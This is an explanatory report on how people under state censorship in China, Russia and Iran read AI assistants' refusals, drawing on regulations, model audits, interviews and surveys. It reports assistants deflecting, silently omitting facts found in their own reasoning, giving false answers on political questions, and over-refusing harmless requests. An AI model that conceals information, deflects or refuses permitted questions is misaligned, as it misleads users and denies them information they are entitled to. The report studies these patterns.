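# How people living under state censorship receive AI assistants' refusals

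## State censorship and the ways an assistant withholds information

An AI assistant is a chatbot that runs on a large language model and answers questions or carries out tasks. Every major assistant withholds some information. It may decline to explain how to build a bomb, or to discuss a massacre that a government wants people to forget. People in China, Russia and Iran meet such refusals in a censored environment, meaning a country where the state blocks, deletes or punishes a substantial range of political information. They may take a refusal for more censorship, accept it, or never notice that anything is missing. The refusal may also protect them, because the answer could have got them in trouble with the police.

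Many people are in this position. China alone had 602 million users of generative AI in December 2025, according to official figures in China Daily's *China records sharp rise in number of generative AI users* (2026).

### Blocking, deletion and flooding

Long before assistants arrived, users in these countries knew three forms of state control.

Blocking cuts off a site or app at the network level, so the page fails to load. *Evading the Locknet*, by Batke and Edelson, describes how China bans Instagram and *The New York Times* and keeps most circumvention tools (software for reaching blocked sites, such as VPNs, Tor and proxies) out of the app stores. Many people there use domestic apps instead and rarely run into a block. Iran blocked Instagram in September 2022, during nationwide protests.

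Chinese users try to keep their posts from being deleted by using homophones, historical allegories and pictures of text; one respondent to a 2024 survey reported making an image a metre long. Governments also press foreign platforms to delete posts. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (Yadav, Ortu and colleagues, 2025) uses a collection of 122,000 posts from Russia, Turkey, India, Germany and France that X, formerly Twitter, took down. Some broke the company's own rules, and others were the subject of a government demand. A missing post looks much the same in either case, so readers of X had difficulty telling the two apart, as users of assistants do now when an assistant withholds information.

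Flooding leaves unwelcome material in place but buries it under official content. For years, Chinese government employees have posted supportive comments in bulk, often to change the subject rather than to win an argument.

### What the three governments require of AI services

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) took effect on 15 August 2023 and cover anyone who offers generative AI to the public on the mainland. Article 4 requires providers to uphold "Core Socialist Values". It prohibits content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines social stability and, in the same sentence, obscenity, the promotion of terrorism and false information. Providers are legally responsible, as producers, for whatever their models write. When they discover illegal content, they must stop the output, retrain the model and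 report to the authorities. Article 20 covers foreign assistants, whose operators are outside the government's reach. If one breaks the rules, the regulator can have other agencies take "technical measures" against it, which in practice allows blocking.

A domestic assistant, one whose operator answers to the user's own government, must also be filed or registered with the regulator. Services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people need a security assessment and a filing. Applications that only call on another company's filed model go through a lighter registration with a local office. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), its notice of new filings for September and October, gives totals of 1,245 filed services and 955 registered applications by 31 October 2026. Eleven months earlier there were 611 and 306, according to CEIAS's *Chinese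 LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), an article from a Slovak institute for Asian studies. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, warns that services that skip the filing risk removal, especially if they have many users.

*Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), a national standard in force since November 2025, sets out what a provider must build to pass. Providers must filter all training data and drop any source in which more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". At least 90 percent of sampled output must be free of 31 listed risks. An appendix describes a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, and two sets of test questions: at least 500 that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should not. The questions it should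 not refuse must include some about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs".

Because of this second set, a company cannot satisfy the standard by having its assistant refuse every question about Chinese history. CEIAS reports that a model may wrongly refuse at most 5 percent of the harmless questions, and that it may pass the sensitive ones either by refusing or by answering within approved limits. The rules therefore give providers good reason to prefer a bland or official answer to an open refusal, although nobody outside the companies can see how often they choose such answers for that reason. It is also unclear how far Chinese companies will follow the standards while they rush out new models, according to *Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025) from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that translates these documents.

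In July 2026 Russia's president signed a law that creates two official grades of large AI model, "sovereign" and "national", according to Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026). Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026) explains the conditions: Russian control of the developer, data centres in Russia under Russian ownership, and confirmation that the model complies with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". Draft rules for confirming compliance appeared on 30 November 2026. They would give an institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences unlimited access to the model's programming interface, and the institute would score the model's answers against reference data, partly using other AI models as judges, according to TV Rain's *Минцифры разработало правила проверки ИИ-моделей в России на соответствие традиционным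 ценностям* (2026). The planned start is 1 March 2027.

The test is voluntary. Passing it can lead to state support and public contracts, according to BFM.ru's *В России ИИ можно будет проверить на духовность и нравственность* (2026). A Chinese provider, by contrast, needs its filing before it can safely serve the public. The Russian law does not ban foreign assistants, but the government may reserve certain uses for sovereign or national models. Thotahewage and Tarasenko (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma* that the list of these uses could grow beyond the state information systems the drafters had in mind.

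It is unclear what Iran requires of a domestic assistant, but the state filters the internet, and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not list Iran among the countries they serve.

### Six ways to withhold an answer

Limits on an assistant can come from four sources. The developer can remove material from the training data so that the model never learns it. Further training can adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until it declines to discuss a subject or repeats an approved line. A separate filter can scan users' questions and the model's answers. The company can also set policy, through standing instructions that the user never sees or decisions about whom to serve.

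| Way of withholding | What the user sees | Where the limit usually sits |
|---|---|---|
| Open refusal | A reply that the assistant will not answer, with or without a reason | Weights, filter or company instructions |
| Deflection | A fluent answer to some other question | Weights or company instructions |
| Omission | A normal answer that lacks a fact or an event | Training data or weights |
| Falsehood | A confident answer that is wrong | Training data or weights |
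| Deletion after the text appears | An answer that forms on the screen and then vanishes | Filter on the service |
| Refusal of service by country | An error message or a failed sign-up | Company policy |

When an assistant deflects, omits information or states a falsehood, it gives no sign of holding anything back, so all three count as unseen omissions. A partial answer, which gives general information but not the specifics the user wanted, is an unseen omission only if it doesn't admit the gap.

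Deflection is the easiest of the three to detect. In April 2026 CEIAS asked four Chinese models 40 questions about each of 37 countries. Asked how Australia views the international order, the model Kimi wrote one sentence about Australia, then turned to the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party and a slogan of Xi Jinping's about humanity's shared future. This is flooding within a single conversation. On the ten most sensitive topics, deflections were more than twice as common in Mandarin as in English, so tests in English probably understate how often Chinese users get them. However, CEIAS reached the models through OpenRouter, an intermediary for developers, rather than through the apps that Chinese people use. It also asked each question only once in each language and used another AI model to score the replies.

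Omission is harder to detect than refusal, and its cause is harder to identify. CEIAS summarises a 2025 paper by Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara, who compared the intermediate reasoning that DeepSeek's model writes out with its final answers. Sensitive facts appeared in the reasoning but were reworded in the answer or left out. In those cases, the model had evidently learned the facts, and the restriction was applied after the training data had been chosen. If the developer had removed the facts from the training data, they would have been missing from both the reasoning and the answer, and an outsider could hardly have distinguished censorship from ignorance. False answers are also hard to attribute to censorship. Another study in the CEIAS summary, published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2026, found that Chinese models invented facts in reply to political questions, but language models also invent facts about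 harmless subjects.

Running the same model in two settings can help show where a limit sits. In *Censorship’s Impact on China’s Chatbots*, Yu compared versions of models on Hugging Face, an international site for sharing models, with the versions on Chinese platforms. This was early in the Chinese approval system, when regulators had approved only about 40 models and applications. Two of the models, Qianwen and Baichuan, sometimes answered differently depending on the platform, which suggests that the limit was in the filter or some other layer of the service. DeepSeek kept to the official line on both, which suggests that the limit was in the weights. A later study of DeepSeek's R1 model, also in the CEIAS summary, found that the censorship persisted when the researchers ran the model on their own machines. Users who download a model therefore avoid the platform's filter, but not any limits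 in the weights.

### Safety refusal and political censorship

A safety refusal is meant to prevent harm to the user or others. Political censorship suppresses content because it is politically sensitive, usually under pressure from a state. Yadav and colleagues treat censorship as a special kind of refusal, and they acknowledge that this definition leaves out "soft" forms such as selective framing, where the assistant does answer.

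They also propose a way to tell the two apart. First they put a politically sensitive request to a model. Then they strip it down to its topics and ask only whether the model can answer questions about them. The stripped version asks for nothing harmful, so they count a refusal of it as censorship. If *R<sub>r</sub>* is the share of original requests that the model refuses outright and *R<sub>c</sub>* the share of stripped ones, then

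*S* = 1 − *R<sub>c</sub>* / *R<sub>r</sub>*

gives the proportion by which refusals fall once the explicit request is gone. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 originals and 10 of the 100 stripped versions. *S* is then 0.75: three quarters of the refusals have gone, and the remaining quarter look like an aversion to the topic itself. The inference is reasonable but not watertight. A clumsy safety filter that reacts to the word "riot" would also refuse the stripped version, and that would be over-refusal (refusing a request that would have done no harm) without any political motive.

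A user has no such tools and sees only one reply. A student in Guangzhou might ask an assistant how protesters in Hong Kong in 2019 kept the police from tracking their phones, and be told that it cannot help with that. Perhaps the company has a general rule against advice on evading the police, and the assistant would also have refused the same question about Paris. Perhaps a keyword filter caught "Hong Kong" next to "protesters". Or the model may have been trained to avoid anything that could help people organise. A foreign assistant with cautious safety rules and a domestic one under Article 4 could give identical replies.

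The student could ask the question about Paris instead and compare the responses. In an example from Yadav and colleagues, a version of Alibaba's Qwen refused a request that was sensitive in China but complied with a counterpart about France. But the user has to think of making the comparison, and doing so may be risky on a Chinese service. Under the standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, providers are to suspend service to people who repeatedly enter "illegal or unhealthy information".

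Even if an assistant gave a reason for refusing, the reason might be ambiguous. The standard's first category of risk lists subversion and separatism alongside violence and pornography, so for a Chinese provider all of these are safety problems. The Chinese word *ānquán* adds to the ambiguity because it means both "safety" and "security". If an assistant declines a question in Chinese on grounds of *ānquán*, the user can't tell from the word alone whose safety is meant.

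Nearly everything known about these refusals comes from questioning models. Yadav and colleagues assembled 3,600 prompts for seven models, the *PNAS Nexus* study used 145 questions on nine, and CEIAS collected thousands of answers from four. None of this work asked people in Guangzhou, Moscow or Tehran what they made of the replies, and few studies do ask users in censored countries. Counting refusals does not show whether users notice them. In a 2015 survey that Batke and Edelson cite, about a fifth of Chinese internet users did not know that foreign sites such as Google were inaccessible. That survey concerned websites, but counting blocked addresses would not have revealed this lack of awareness.

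## The view that users read a refusal as censorship

People who have lived with blocked sites and deleted posts have good reason to suspect politics when an assistant won't answer. In their experience, information has often been missing because the state wanted it gone, and usually nobody told them so. On this view, they expect the same of AI. A company may refuse a question about explosives or police tactics purely for safety, but a user in China or Russia will tend to blame political limits and will lose more trust in the assistant than a user in Canada would.

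Interviews in China offer some evidence that users connect an assistant's caution with censorship. There is almost no evidence on how these users compare with users elsewhere.

### Twenty interviews in Shanghai

The most direct testimony comes from *Which AI do you trust?*, by Chen Qu and Wilfred Yang Wang in Melbourne Asia Review. Between January and March 2025, they interviewed 20 regular AI users in Shanghai, including office workers, students and small business owners, recruited through community contacts and an open call online. Seventeen of the 20 strongly preferred Chinese tools such as Doubao, DeepSeek and ERNIE Bot to American ones such as ChatGPT and Claude.

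Their reasons were rarely technical. An office worker in her thirties liked Doubao because her data stayed in China, where she could at least complain to someone if it leaked. A high school teacher in her forties used Doubao to prepare lessons and compared this to supporting her own team. A product manager used DeepSeek at work because he thought it was safer for company data, but he sometimes used ChatGPT for something more creative.

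Some interviewees were nevertheless suspicious of the Chinese tools. A lawyer in his forties said that domestic AI often seemed to be "wearing a cultural or political filter". When he asked a Chinese assistant about the government's shortcomings, he got only "template-like, pre-set answers that never mention any real flaws". ChatGPT answered the same question with several specific criticisms, and he trusted it more for that. A university student in his twenties felt that Chinese AI was closer to his culture but did not fully trust it, because "sometimes it feels like it hides things or gives 'official' answers".

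A graduate student in her twenties generally used DeepSeek because she worried that ChatGPT might pass her data to the US government. But she took complaints about her university to ChatGPT, so that the Chinese government would not find out and cause her trouble. She was afraid of surveillance and did not mention any refusal or evasion, so her case is not evidence that users read a refusal as censorship. She might have kept those complaints for ChatGPT even if DeepSeek had answered them well.

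The lawyer and the male student do support the view, although neither described an open refusal. Both received answers they found hollow and suspected that the assistants had left things out without telling them. The lawyer could compare his answers with a second assistant's, while the student had only an impression.

Qu and Wang argue that when a domestic assistant answers too cautiously, users infer that it is withholding something, and that a blunter answer from another assistant strengthens this impression. They also distinguish procedural trust, which is confidence in the rules that govern a service and in what happens to the user's data, from epistemic trust, which is confidence that the answers are candid and complete. A user can have plenty of procedural trust and little epistemic trust, so someone who recognizes an answer about politics as evasive may still be happy to use the same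 assistant for everything else.

Qu and Wang give a number only for the preference for Chinese tools. They write that "many" interviewees asked Chinese and foreign assistants different kinds of questions, and that "a few" thought foreign ones offered freedom from local scrutiny, so it is unclear how many of the 20 read caution as censorship. All of them lived in one rich, well-connected city, and those who compared Chinese assistants with ChatGPT had found a way to reach a service that OpenAI does not offer in mainland China. They also described their habits from memory. Some may have toned down their political complaints in front of researchers, which would make suspicion look rarer than it is.

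A second set of Chinese interviews comes closer to describing open refusals, but about sex rather than politics. *Fast-food Intimacy* (Lai and Cheon, 2026) reports interviews with 16 users of an AI boyfriend on the social app Soul. One interviewee complained that it always claimed to like her emotionally, not physically, which felt "scripted and fake". Another had learned to avoid banned words by joking about doing squats in his arms. The strongest passage is a diary entry about a mildly obscene joke. The app withdrew the message, the AI replied only "Please don't say that", and the diarist felt a little humiliated and reminded that "the algorithm is always watching". However, the diarist is the paper's first author, so the entry is a researcher's reflection and not independent testimony.

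Lai and Cheon connect this to Chinese rules against obscenity, but the users they quote on the subject talk about banned words and fake lines and do not mention the government. Lai and Cheon also report that participants thought political topics were risky and stayed vague about them. This suggests that some users sense the limits of a domestic assistant and adjust to them in advance, in which case they would rarely see a political refusal.

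### What a user can infer from one refusal

Since a safety rule and a political limit can produce the same refusal, a user has to infer the cause. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, helps explain why two people can draw different conclusions from the same reply. The numbers below are assumptions chosen for illustration, and nobody has measured them.

Suppose that an assistant either follows political limits or is merely cautious. If it follows political limits, it refuses a certain sensitive question with probability 0.6. If it is merely cautious, it refuses with probability 0.1. Let *p* be the user's suspicion, before asking, that the assistant follows political limits. After a refusal the suspicion becomes

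*p*′ = 0.6*p* / (0.6*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*))

A user with long experience of censorship might put the probability of censorship at 0.3 before a refusal and at 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.07), or 0.72, after it. A user with no such experience might move from 0.05 to 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.095), or 0.24. Both reasoned correctly from the same evidence, but only the first now thinks censorship likely. The first user's suspicion rose by 42 percentage points and the second's by 19. This is the best argument for expecting a safety refusal to reduce trust more in a censored environment.

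With these probabilities, a refusal raises suspicion most when the user starts at about 0.29. A user who starts at 0.9 moves only to 0.98, because there is little trust left to lose. The argument therefore applies best to people who have doubts about an assistant but have not made up their minds, and poorly to those who already consider it a mouthpiece or have never noticed censorship. Living in China does not guarantee a high starting suspicion, since some of the survey respondents did not know that Google was inaccessible.

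A record of clumsy refusals could weaken the inference. If a merely cautious assistant refused such questions with probability 0.3 instead of 0.1, the user who started at 0.3 would end at 0.46. Someone who has watched an assistant refuse a chemistry exercise has less reason to see politics in the next refusal. An assistant may also fail to answer because it doesn't know the answer. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), a study of how models respond to questions about political figures, counted some replies as refusals only because the model said it did not know the person.

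A stated reason helps only if the user can check it. A merely cautious assistant and a politically limited one could both say "I can't help with this for safety reasons", so that sentence leaves suspicion at 0.72. But suppose the assistant tells the student in Guangzhou who asked about the Hong Kong protesters that it gives no advice on evading the police in any country. The student can test this by asking about Paris. If a merely cautious assistant would refuse that question with probability 0.8 and a politically limited one with probability 0.2, a refusal lowers the student's suspicion from 0.72 to 0.39, while an answer raises it to 0.91.

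Chinese users do check companies' explanations when they care enough. In April 2026 the government issued rules for AI services that simulate human personalities, and several companies restricted or withdrew user-created AI companions before the rules took effect in July. *When AI Companions Disappear* (Yuan, Wang et al., 2026) analysed 89 posts about this on the social network RedNote and more than 3,400 comments and replies. Users read the regulations, compared the companies' notices and tested which functions still worked on which accounts.

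Users disagreed about why Doubao had withdrawn its companions. One argued that if the rules had forced the withdrawal, more permissive services should have faced restrictions too. This user suspected that Doubao's owner, ByteDance, was steering people towards Maoxiang, another of its products. A commenter objected that the two products were not comparable because Maoxiang had different safeguards and was meant for role-play. Elsewhere in the discussions, some people called the regulation the root cause and others blamed the pursuit of paying customers.

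These users were reacting to the withdrawal of a service rather than a refusal to answer a question. Still, their discussions are evidence against a simple version of the view, in which people under censorship blame the state for every restriction. The users also considered commercial motives, which the two-way choice in the calculation leaves out. The setting may have encouraged them to consider such motives, since blaming a company is safer than blaming the government on a Chinese platform.

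### Whether the loss of trust is greater than elsewhere

Refusals annoy people even when the questions aren't political. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 people rate an AI system's replies to 18 general questions that excluded polarising topics such as politics and religion. Some replies were correct, some were false, and in most versions of the experiment some were refusals. Participants liked the refusals least, even less than the false answers, which they recognised as less accurate than the correct ones. They also rated the system's other answers no more accurate than those of a system that never refused, so they did not take refusing as a sign of care.

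Part of a Chinese or Russian user's displeasure at a refusal is therefore probably what users elsewhere feel too. To measure how much censorship adds, a researcher would have to show the same refusal to people inside and outside a censored environment and compare how far their trust fell. No study discussed here did this.

Suspicion of political limits also exists in democracies. In *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026), a study of women who had asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health, participants worried that the systems might censor information on abortion and contraception in some American states. This suggests that suspicion depends partly on the subject, so an American asking about abortion might start with a higher *p* than a Chinese user asking about tax.

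### Testimony from Russia and Iran

Russia had a well-documented dispute over refusals, but it was between officials and a company rather than ordinary users. In May 2024 Valery Fadeyev, the head of the Presidential Human Rights Council, complained about two Russian voice assistants, Alisa from the technology company Yandex and Marusia from the social network VKontakte. He said they would not answer questions about the ownership of Donbas or the 2022 massacre of civilians in the Ukrainian town of Bucha. Fadeyev insisted that this was "not a question of censorship" and called it a matter of the nation's attitude to its history, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Head of Russia’s Human Rights Council condemns Yandex voice assistants* (2024). Earlier that month the former president Dmitry Medvedev had called Yandex's chatbot a "terrible coward" for dodging questions.

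*Russia's Human Rights Chief Slams Chatbots for Dodging Ukraine War Questions* (The Moscow Times, 2024) quotes a different explanation from Alexander Kraynov, Yandex's head of AI development. He said avoidance was the best the company could do for the time being, since a bad answer would most likely have led to a ban. A user who suspected political pressure behind Alisa's silence would have been right. Fadeyev and Medvedev, who knew the same system at least as well as any user, read the silence as timidity. Officials have an interest in denying censorship, but loyal citizens who hold no office might reason the same way.

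News reports describe Russian assistants evading questions about Putin in ways users could notice. Meduza's *A useless add-on* (2025) reports that Yandex's model in Ruwiki, a censored copy of Wikipedia, had stopped asking people to change the topic when they asked about him and gave vague replies instead. In Meduza's *Ethics abroad, control at home* (2026), the researcher Anna Ryzhova discusses why Yandex's Alice AI and Sberbank's GigaChat both refuse even innocent questions about him. Neither article records what ordinary users made of these replies.

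The nearest thing to evidence on ordinary Russians comes from five focus groups that Sokolov, Gabaydulin and Sukhonina (2025) describe in *Ответы нейросетей на запросы пользователей*. Participants rated texts from ChatGPT, Gemini, the Chinese assistant Yuanbao and two Russian models, YandexGPT and GigaChat. They repeatedly said they feared hidden values and ideological bias, but found almost none in the texts. They objected much more to pictures. Some image generators, prompted for associations with the word "Russia", had produced bleak scenes, which participants felt showed the country through foreign eyes.

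The focus group participants directed their political suspicion abroad, which the view does not predict. But the study did not examine reactions to refusals, and the Russian science ministry funded it under a state assignment. Participants may also have been reluctant to criticize the Russian state in a focus group held in Russia.

Iranian users have spoken mainly about getting access to AI assistants. In *AI Ethics and Social Norms* (2025), which draws on interviews in Iran, Germany and the United States, Iranian participants complained about sanctions and about needing a VPN to reach ChatGPT. Two governments restrict their access, so even an error message has more than one possible political cause. Filterwatch's *Exploring the Lived Experience of Iranian Users During Internet Blackouts* (2026) also relies on interviews, but it is about internet shutdowns.

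Michigan Public (2025) reported on a woman in Tehran who could reach ChatGPT during the war of June 2025, when Google and other search engines were not working. She asked whether her building would be a target and whether people she loved would die. ChatGPT tried to give her safety advice but had no good answers to these questions. No assistant could have known the answers, so her experience is weak evidence of how Iranians interpret a deliberate refusal.

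Twenty interviews in Shanghai are very little evidence, and they cannot show how users in Vietnam, Turkey and the Gulf states read refusals, because those users live under different restrictions.

### When a foreign assistant refuses

Most of the suspicion in the Chinese interviews is directed at domestic assistants, and ChatGPT seemed more trustworthy by comparison. Even Fadeyev, who had expected harsh Western propaganda on Ukraine, was impressed that it gave the opinions of both sides. A foreign assistant might lose this trust if it also refused. None of the interviewees whom Qu and Wang quote describes a refusal by ChatGPT, so that possibility has to be judged from the reasons they gave for trusting it.

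The lawyer trusted ChatGPT because of what it told him, so if it had also declined to criticise the Chinese government, he would have had no reason to prefer it on that subject. The graduate student trusted it because the Chinese authorities could not reach it, and a refusal would not change that. She might find ChatGPT unhelpful but still think it was the safer place to complain about her university.

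On the assumed numbers, one refusal does limited damage. A user who starts with a suspicion of 0.05 towards a foreign assistant would raise it to 0.24 after a refusal, still below the 0.3 they start with for a domestic one. A second refusal would raise it to 0.65 if the two were independent. They often won't be, because a single safety rule can produce many refusals, and a user who realises this should learn less from the second than from the first.

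Foreign companies' models refuse political questions too. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, the three models that most often declined in their own words were YandexGPT, Alibaba's Qwen and the model from the French company Mistral. A Chinese user who met such a refusal might suspect the company of giving in to Beijing, or of serving Western interests, as the Russian focus groups suspected the pictures did. Qu and Wang point out that foreign assistants also have filters, which reflect Western laws and values, and that an answer may feel "more real" only because it suits the user's own idea of frankness.

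An assistant can also lose credibility without refusing anything. Factnameh and Gazzetta's *How five AI models source Iran-related information in Persian* (2026) describes a pilot study in which native speakers asked five models political questions. With many of the models, a small change in a question's wording could turn an answer based on human-rights documentation into one that followed the Iranian state's line. An Iranian who noticed this might well suspect the government's influence, even though the model was largely echoing the question's vocabulary.

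## The view that many users accept or do not miss withheld information

Most of the Shanghai interviewees preferred Chinese assistants, although some suspected them of hiding things. Evidently suspicion does not always drive people away. An assistant may even be able to decline political questions without losing much of the general public's trust.

There are three reasons to think that many users accept or do not miss withheld information. People who trust their government may feel that it has a right to restrict what an assistant discusses. People who have watched posts vanish for years may treat a refusal as routine. People with no interest in the missing information never ask for it, so they never see a refusal. Nearly all the evidence comes from China. Researchers questioned people about AI assistants only for the first reason, and the rest of the evidence concerns websites and social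 media.

### Trust in the government behind the limits

People with high institutional trust, meaning confidence in the government and in the bodies that regulate technology, may see a refusal as legitimate. They may believe that whoever withholds the answer has the right to do so and is acting fairly, even if they would have liked to know it. According to Melbourne Asia Review, some people in Shanghai saw what others called filtering as responsible.

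Huang, Jia and Pan (2026), in *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage*, surveyed 405 adults in mainland China between February and April 2025. Most were students, and all had used at least one Chinese and one foreign AI product in the previous three months. Respondents rated DeepSeek and ChatGPT on five-point scales. Some items measured trust in the assistant's competence, such as whether it was accurate and could handle complex tasks. Others measured emotional trust, such as whether the respondent would share moods and ideas with it and expect support.

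DeepSeek averaged higher than ChatGPT on both competence (3.58 against 3.50) and emotional trust (3.44 against 3.18). The effect size, which divides a difference by the typical spread of the scores, is tiny for competence (0.13) and modest but clear for emotional trust (0.38).

The gaps depended on what people thought of the government. Respondents answered questions such as whether officials responsible for AI were trustworthy and whether the Party cared about ordinary citizens. In the table, "low" and "high" mean one standard deviation below and above the average on these questions.

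| Type of trust | Institutional trust | DeepSeek | ChatGPT | DeepSeek's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Low | 3.36 | 3.38 | −0.02 |
| Competence | High | 3.81 | 3.62 | 0.19 |
| Emotional | Low | 3.20 | 3.11 | 0.09 |
| Emotional | High | 3.68 | 3.25 | 0.43 |

DeepSeek's lead in competence disappeared among people with low institutional trust. It was larger than average among those with high institutional trust, and DeepSeek's lead in emotional trust was even larger in that group.

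Huang and colleagues conclude that trust in the state softens users' reactions to the content limits on domestic assistants. They argue that users who trust the government know about these limits and excuse them, seeing them as "protective affordances rather than technical flaws". They have not shown this, but if they had, it would be the best possible evidence for the view.

The questionnaire did not show respondents a refusal or ask whether they had ever received one, whether they thought DeepSeek withheld anything, or how they felt about it if they did. The same ratings could come from people who never discuss politics with an assistant, or from people who had received a refusal and resented it but liked DeepSeek's command of Chinese or its price. National pride could also explain the ratings, since the survey began only weeks after DeepSeek's R1 model had made the company famous around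 the world.

The items on competence did not cover candour either. The Shanghai lawyer who found Chinese assistants evasive about the government could truthfully have given DeepSeek the highest ratings for accuracy and reliability in his daily work.

The figures also fit the theory less neatly than Huang and colleagues suggest. Respondents who distrust the state rated the foreign and domestic assistants about equally, although the researchers expected restrictions to make foreign assistants more attractive to them. They also rated ChatGPT lower than trusting respondents did. The questions on institutional trust may partly have measured a general readiness to trust things, or to agree with statements in surveys.

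To test whether institutional trust buffers the effect of a refusal, a researcher could show the same political refusal to people with high and low institutional trust and measure their trust in the assistant before and after. If the theory is right, trust in the assistant should fall less among people with high institutional trust.

The survey's respondents had reached ChatGPT, usually through a VPN or a mirror service, and on average they still trusted DeepSeek slightly more. Any limits they had noticed in DeepSeek had not ruined its reputation with them. People who use only domestic assistants might trust those assistants even more, but the survey excluded such people.

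### Getting used to censorship

Someone who distrusts the state may still accept deleted posts as part of life online. In *Essays on Censorship and Public Opinion in Authoritarian Regimes* (2024), the political scientist Tony Zirui Yang calls this normalisation and explains it by arguing that people object less to censorship when it expands to cover harmless content as well.

Tony Yang examined about 28 million censored items from Chinese social media. Most had nothing to do with politically threatening topics, according to PoliSciData's *Censoring the Small Stuff*, a summary of Yang's article. In two survey experiments in China, respondents who saw examples of both political and non-political censored content expressed more support for censorship and the regime than those who saw only political examples.

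When censors delete gossip and sexual content as well as criticism of the government, they apparently look less like a government protecting itself and more like one looking after the public. Chinese AI rules encourage this impression by listing subversion and obscenity together. A user who has seen Doubao refuse to write an erotic story or answer a question about gambling may think it refuses to discuss a political scandal for the same reason.

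Clumsy refusals can leave a user unsure whether the next one is political. Tony Yang's respondents had no such doubt, because the experiment told them that political content was being censored, but they still minded the censorship less.

This is difficult to apply to assistants for two reasons. First, the national standard limits refusals of harmless questions, so a compliant assistant should produce few of the pointless refusals that would make political ones look ordinary. Second, most deleted posts belong to somebody else, whereas an assistant refuses a question that the user cared enough to type. People may tolerate censorship in general and still be annoyed when it happens to them.

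Ordinary people also take part in censorship. In another of Tony Yang's studies, which PoliSciData also summarises, more than half of the respondents said they had reported content to a platform, and those who had were more likely to support the censorship system. Supporters would naturally report more, but reporting also seems to produce some of the support, since respondents whom the researcher encouraged to report simulated posts became more supportive. Assistants with a button for reporting a bad answer could conceivably have the same effect, though nobody has tested this.

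Users' acceptance of censorship also seems to depend on how platforms carry it out. At a conference in June 2026, Wenqing Cheng presented a study of about 780 users of Weibo, a Chinese social network similar to X. According to *User Experiences of Censorship in China* (Bruns, 2026), users who received notices of censorship tended to trust the platform's algorithms more, and those who trusted the algorithms were more supportive of censorship. Hidden restrictions on a post's reach were associated with less trust. The survey was conducted only once, so it cannot show which came first, and Bruns warns that respondents may have censored their own answers.

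Acceptance may therefore depend on how much people know. In *Knowing Is Disturbing*, Guo and Kostka note that Chinese propaganda normalises digital surveillance and censorship while much of the system stays hidden. They used a survey experiment and 50 interviews to study how people react emotionally to learning more about it. A user who accepts an occasional refusal has not necessarily thought about a library of 10,000 forbidden keywords, and might feel differently after reading about one.

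### Low demand for the missing information

Many people would not look at censored material even if they could. The best evidence comes from *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2018), by Chen and the economist David Yang, which the *American Economic Review* published in 2019. Chen and Yang recruited about 1,800 students at two Beijing universities, one of them the most liberal in the country, and followed them for 18 months from late 2015.

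They set aside 331 students who already used circumvention tools and assigned the other 1,476 at random. About two-thirds received a free 18-month subscription to a premium tool, which took less than a minute to set up. About two-thirds also received four months of encouragement to read foreign news. For the first two months, newsletters introduced these students to blocked news sites and pointed out that the sites covered sensitive events differently from Chinese ones. For the next two, the students could earn $2.50 in each of four quizzes by finding an answer on the front page of the Chinese edition of *The New York Times*. Some students received only access, some only encouragement, some both and some neither.

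Free access alone had little effect. Only 55 percent of the students who were given the tool without encouragement activated it. Delivery problems do not explain this, since 86 percent of the students who won a free video-streaming account activated it within a week. Even those who actively used the tool spent their time on Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter, and fewer than 5 percent of them regularly visited foreign news sites.

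Encouragement made students with access 14 percentage points more likely to activate the tool. During the quizzes, those who had activated it read *The New York Times* for an average of 5.6 minutes a week, and they kept reading after the payments stopped. By comparison, the newspaper's American subscribers averaged only 12.9 minutes on its site. The students' reading time more than doubled when the Panama Papers revealed the offshore wealth of political leaders' relatives. At the end of the experiment, 23 percent of the encouraged group paid to keep the tool.

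The reading had large effects. Chen and Yang asked seven questions about recent news that Chinese media had censored, and students with access and encouragement got about 0.9 more of them right. These students did no better on news that Chinese media had covered. They were 42 percent more likely to have heard of protests in Greater China, such as Hong Kong's Umbrella Movement of 2014. Their forecasts of economic growth, which earned money if accurate, were 0.9 percentage points lower. Their trust in the central government was 1.58 points lower on a scale from 0 to 10, a drop of about a fifth. They were no more likely to report taking part in protests, but many more planned to study abroad.

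Chen and Yang argue that the students had not sought out foreign news before because they underestimated how much they would learn from it. Those who read it came to value it more highly and to trust Chinese outlets less. Almost all the students already knew about censorship, with fewer than 1 percent unaware in the first survey that the Chinese internet was censored. The newsletters alone had little effect, so the students did not simply lack the names of foreign newspapers. Fear was probably not the main obstacle either, since a prize of $2.50 would hardly overcome serious fear of the police. A majority of both sexes also used the tool to look at pornography, even though they knew it logged their browsing.

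This is strong evidence that people can know about censorship and have a free way around it, yet not use it. A student who wouldn't click on a foreign newspaper probably wouldn't ask an assistant about the Panama Papers either, and so wouldn't encounter a refusal. The participants were young, educated and close to the centre of Chinese politics, which makes their indifference more striking. However, the best-informed students were missing from the experimental groups, because more than a fifth of the participants from the elite university already used circumvention tools.

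But the experiment cannot show that refusals are harmless when they occur. Low demand keeps refusals rare without making them less harmful. Only people who ask can be refused, and by asking they have shown some of the demand that most of the students lacked.

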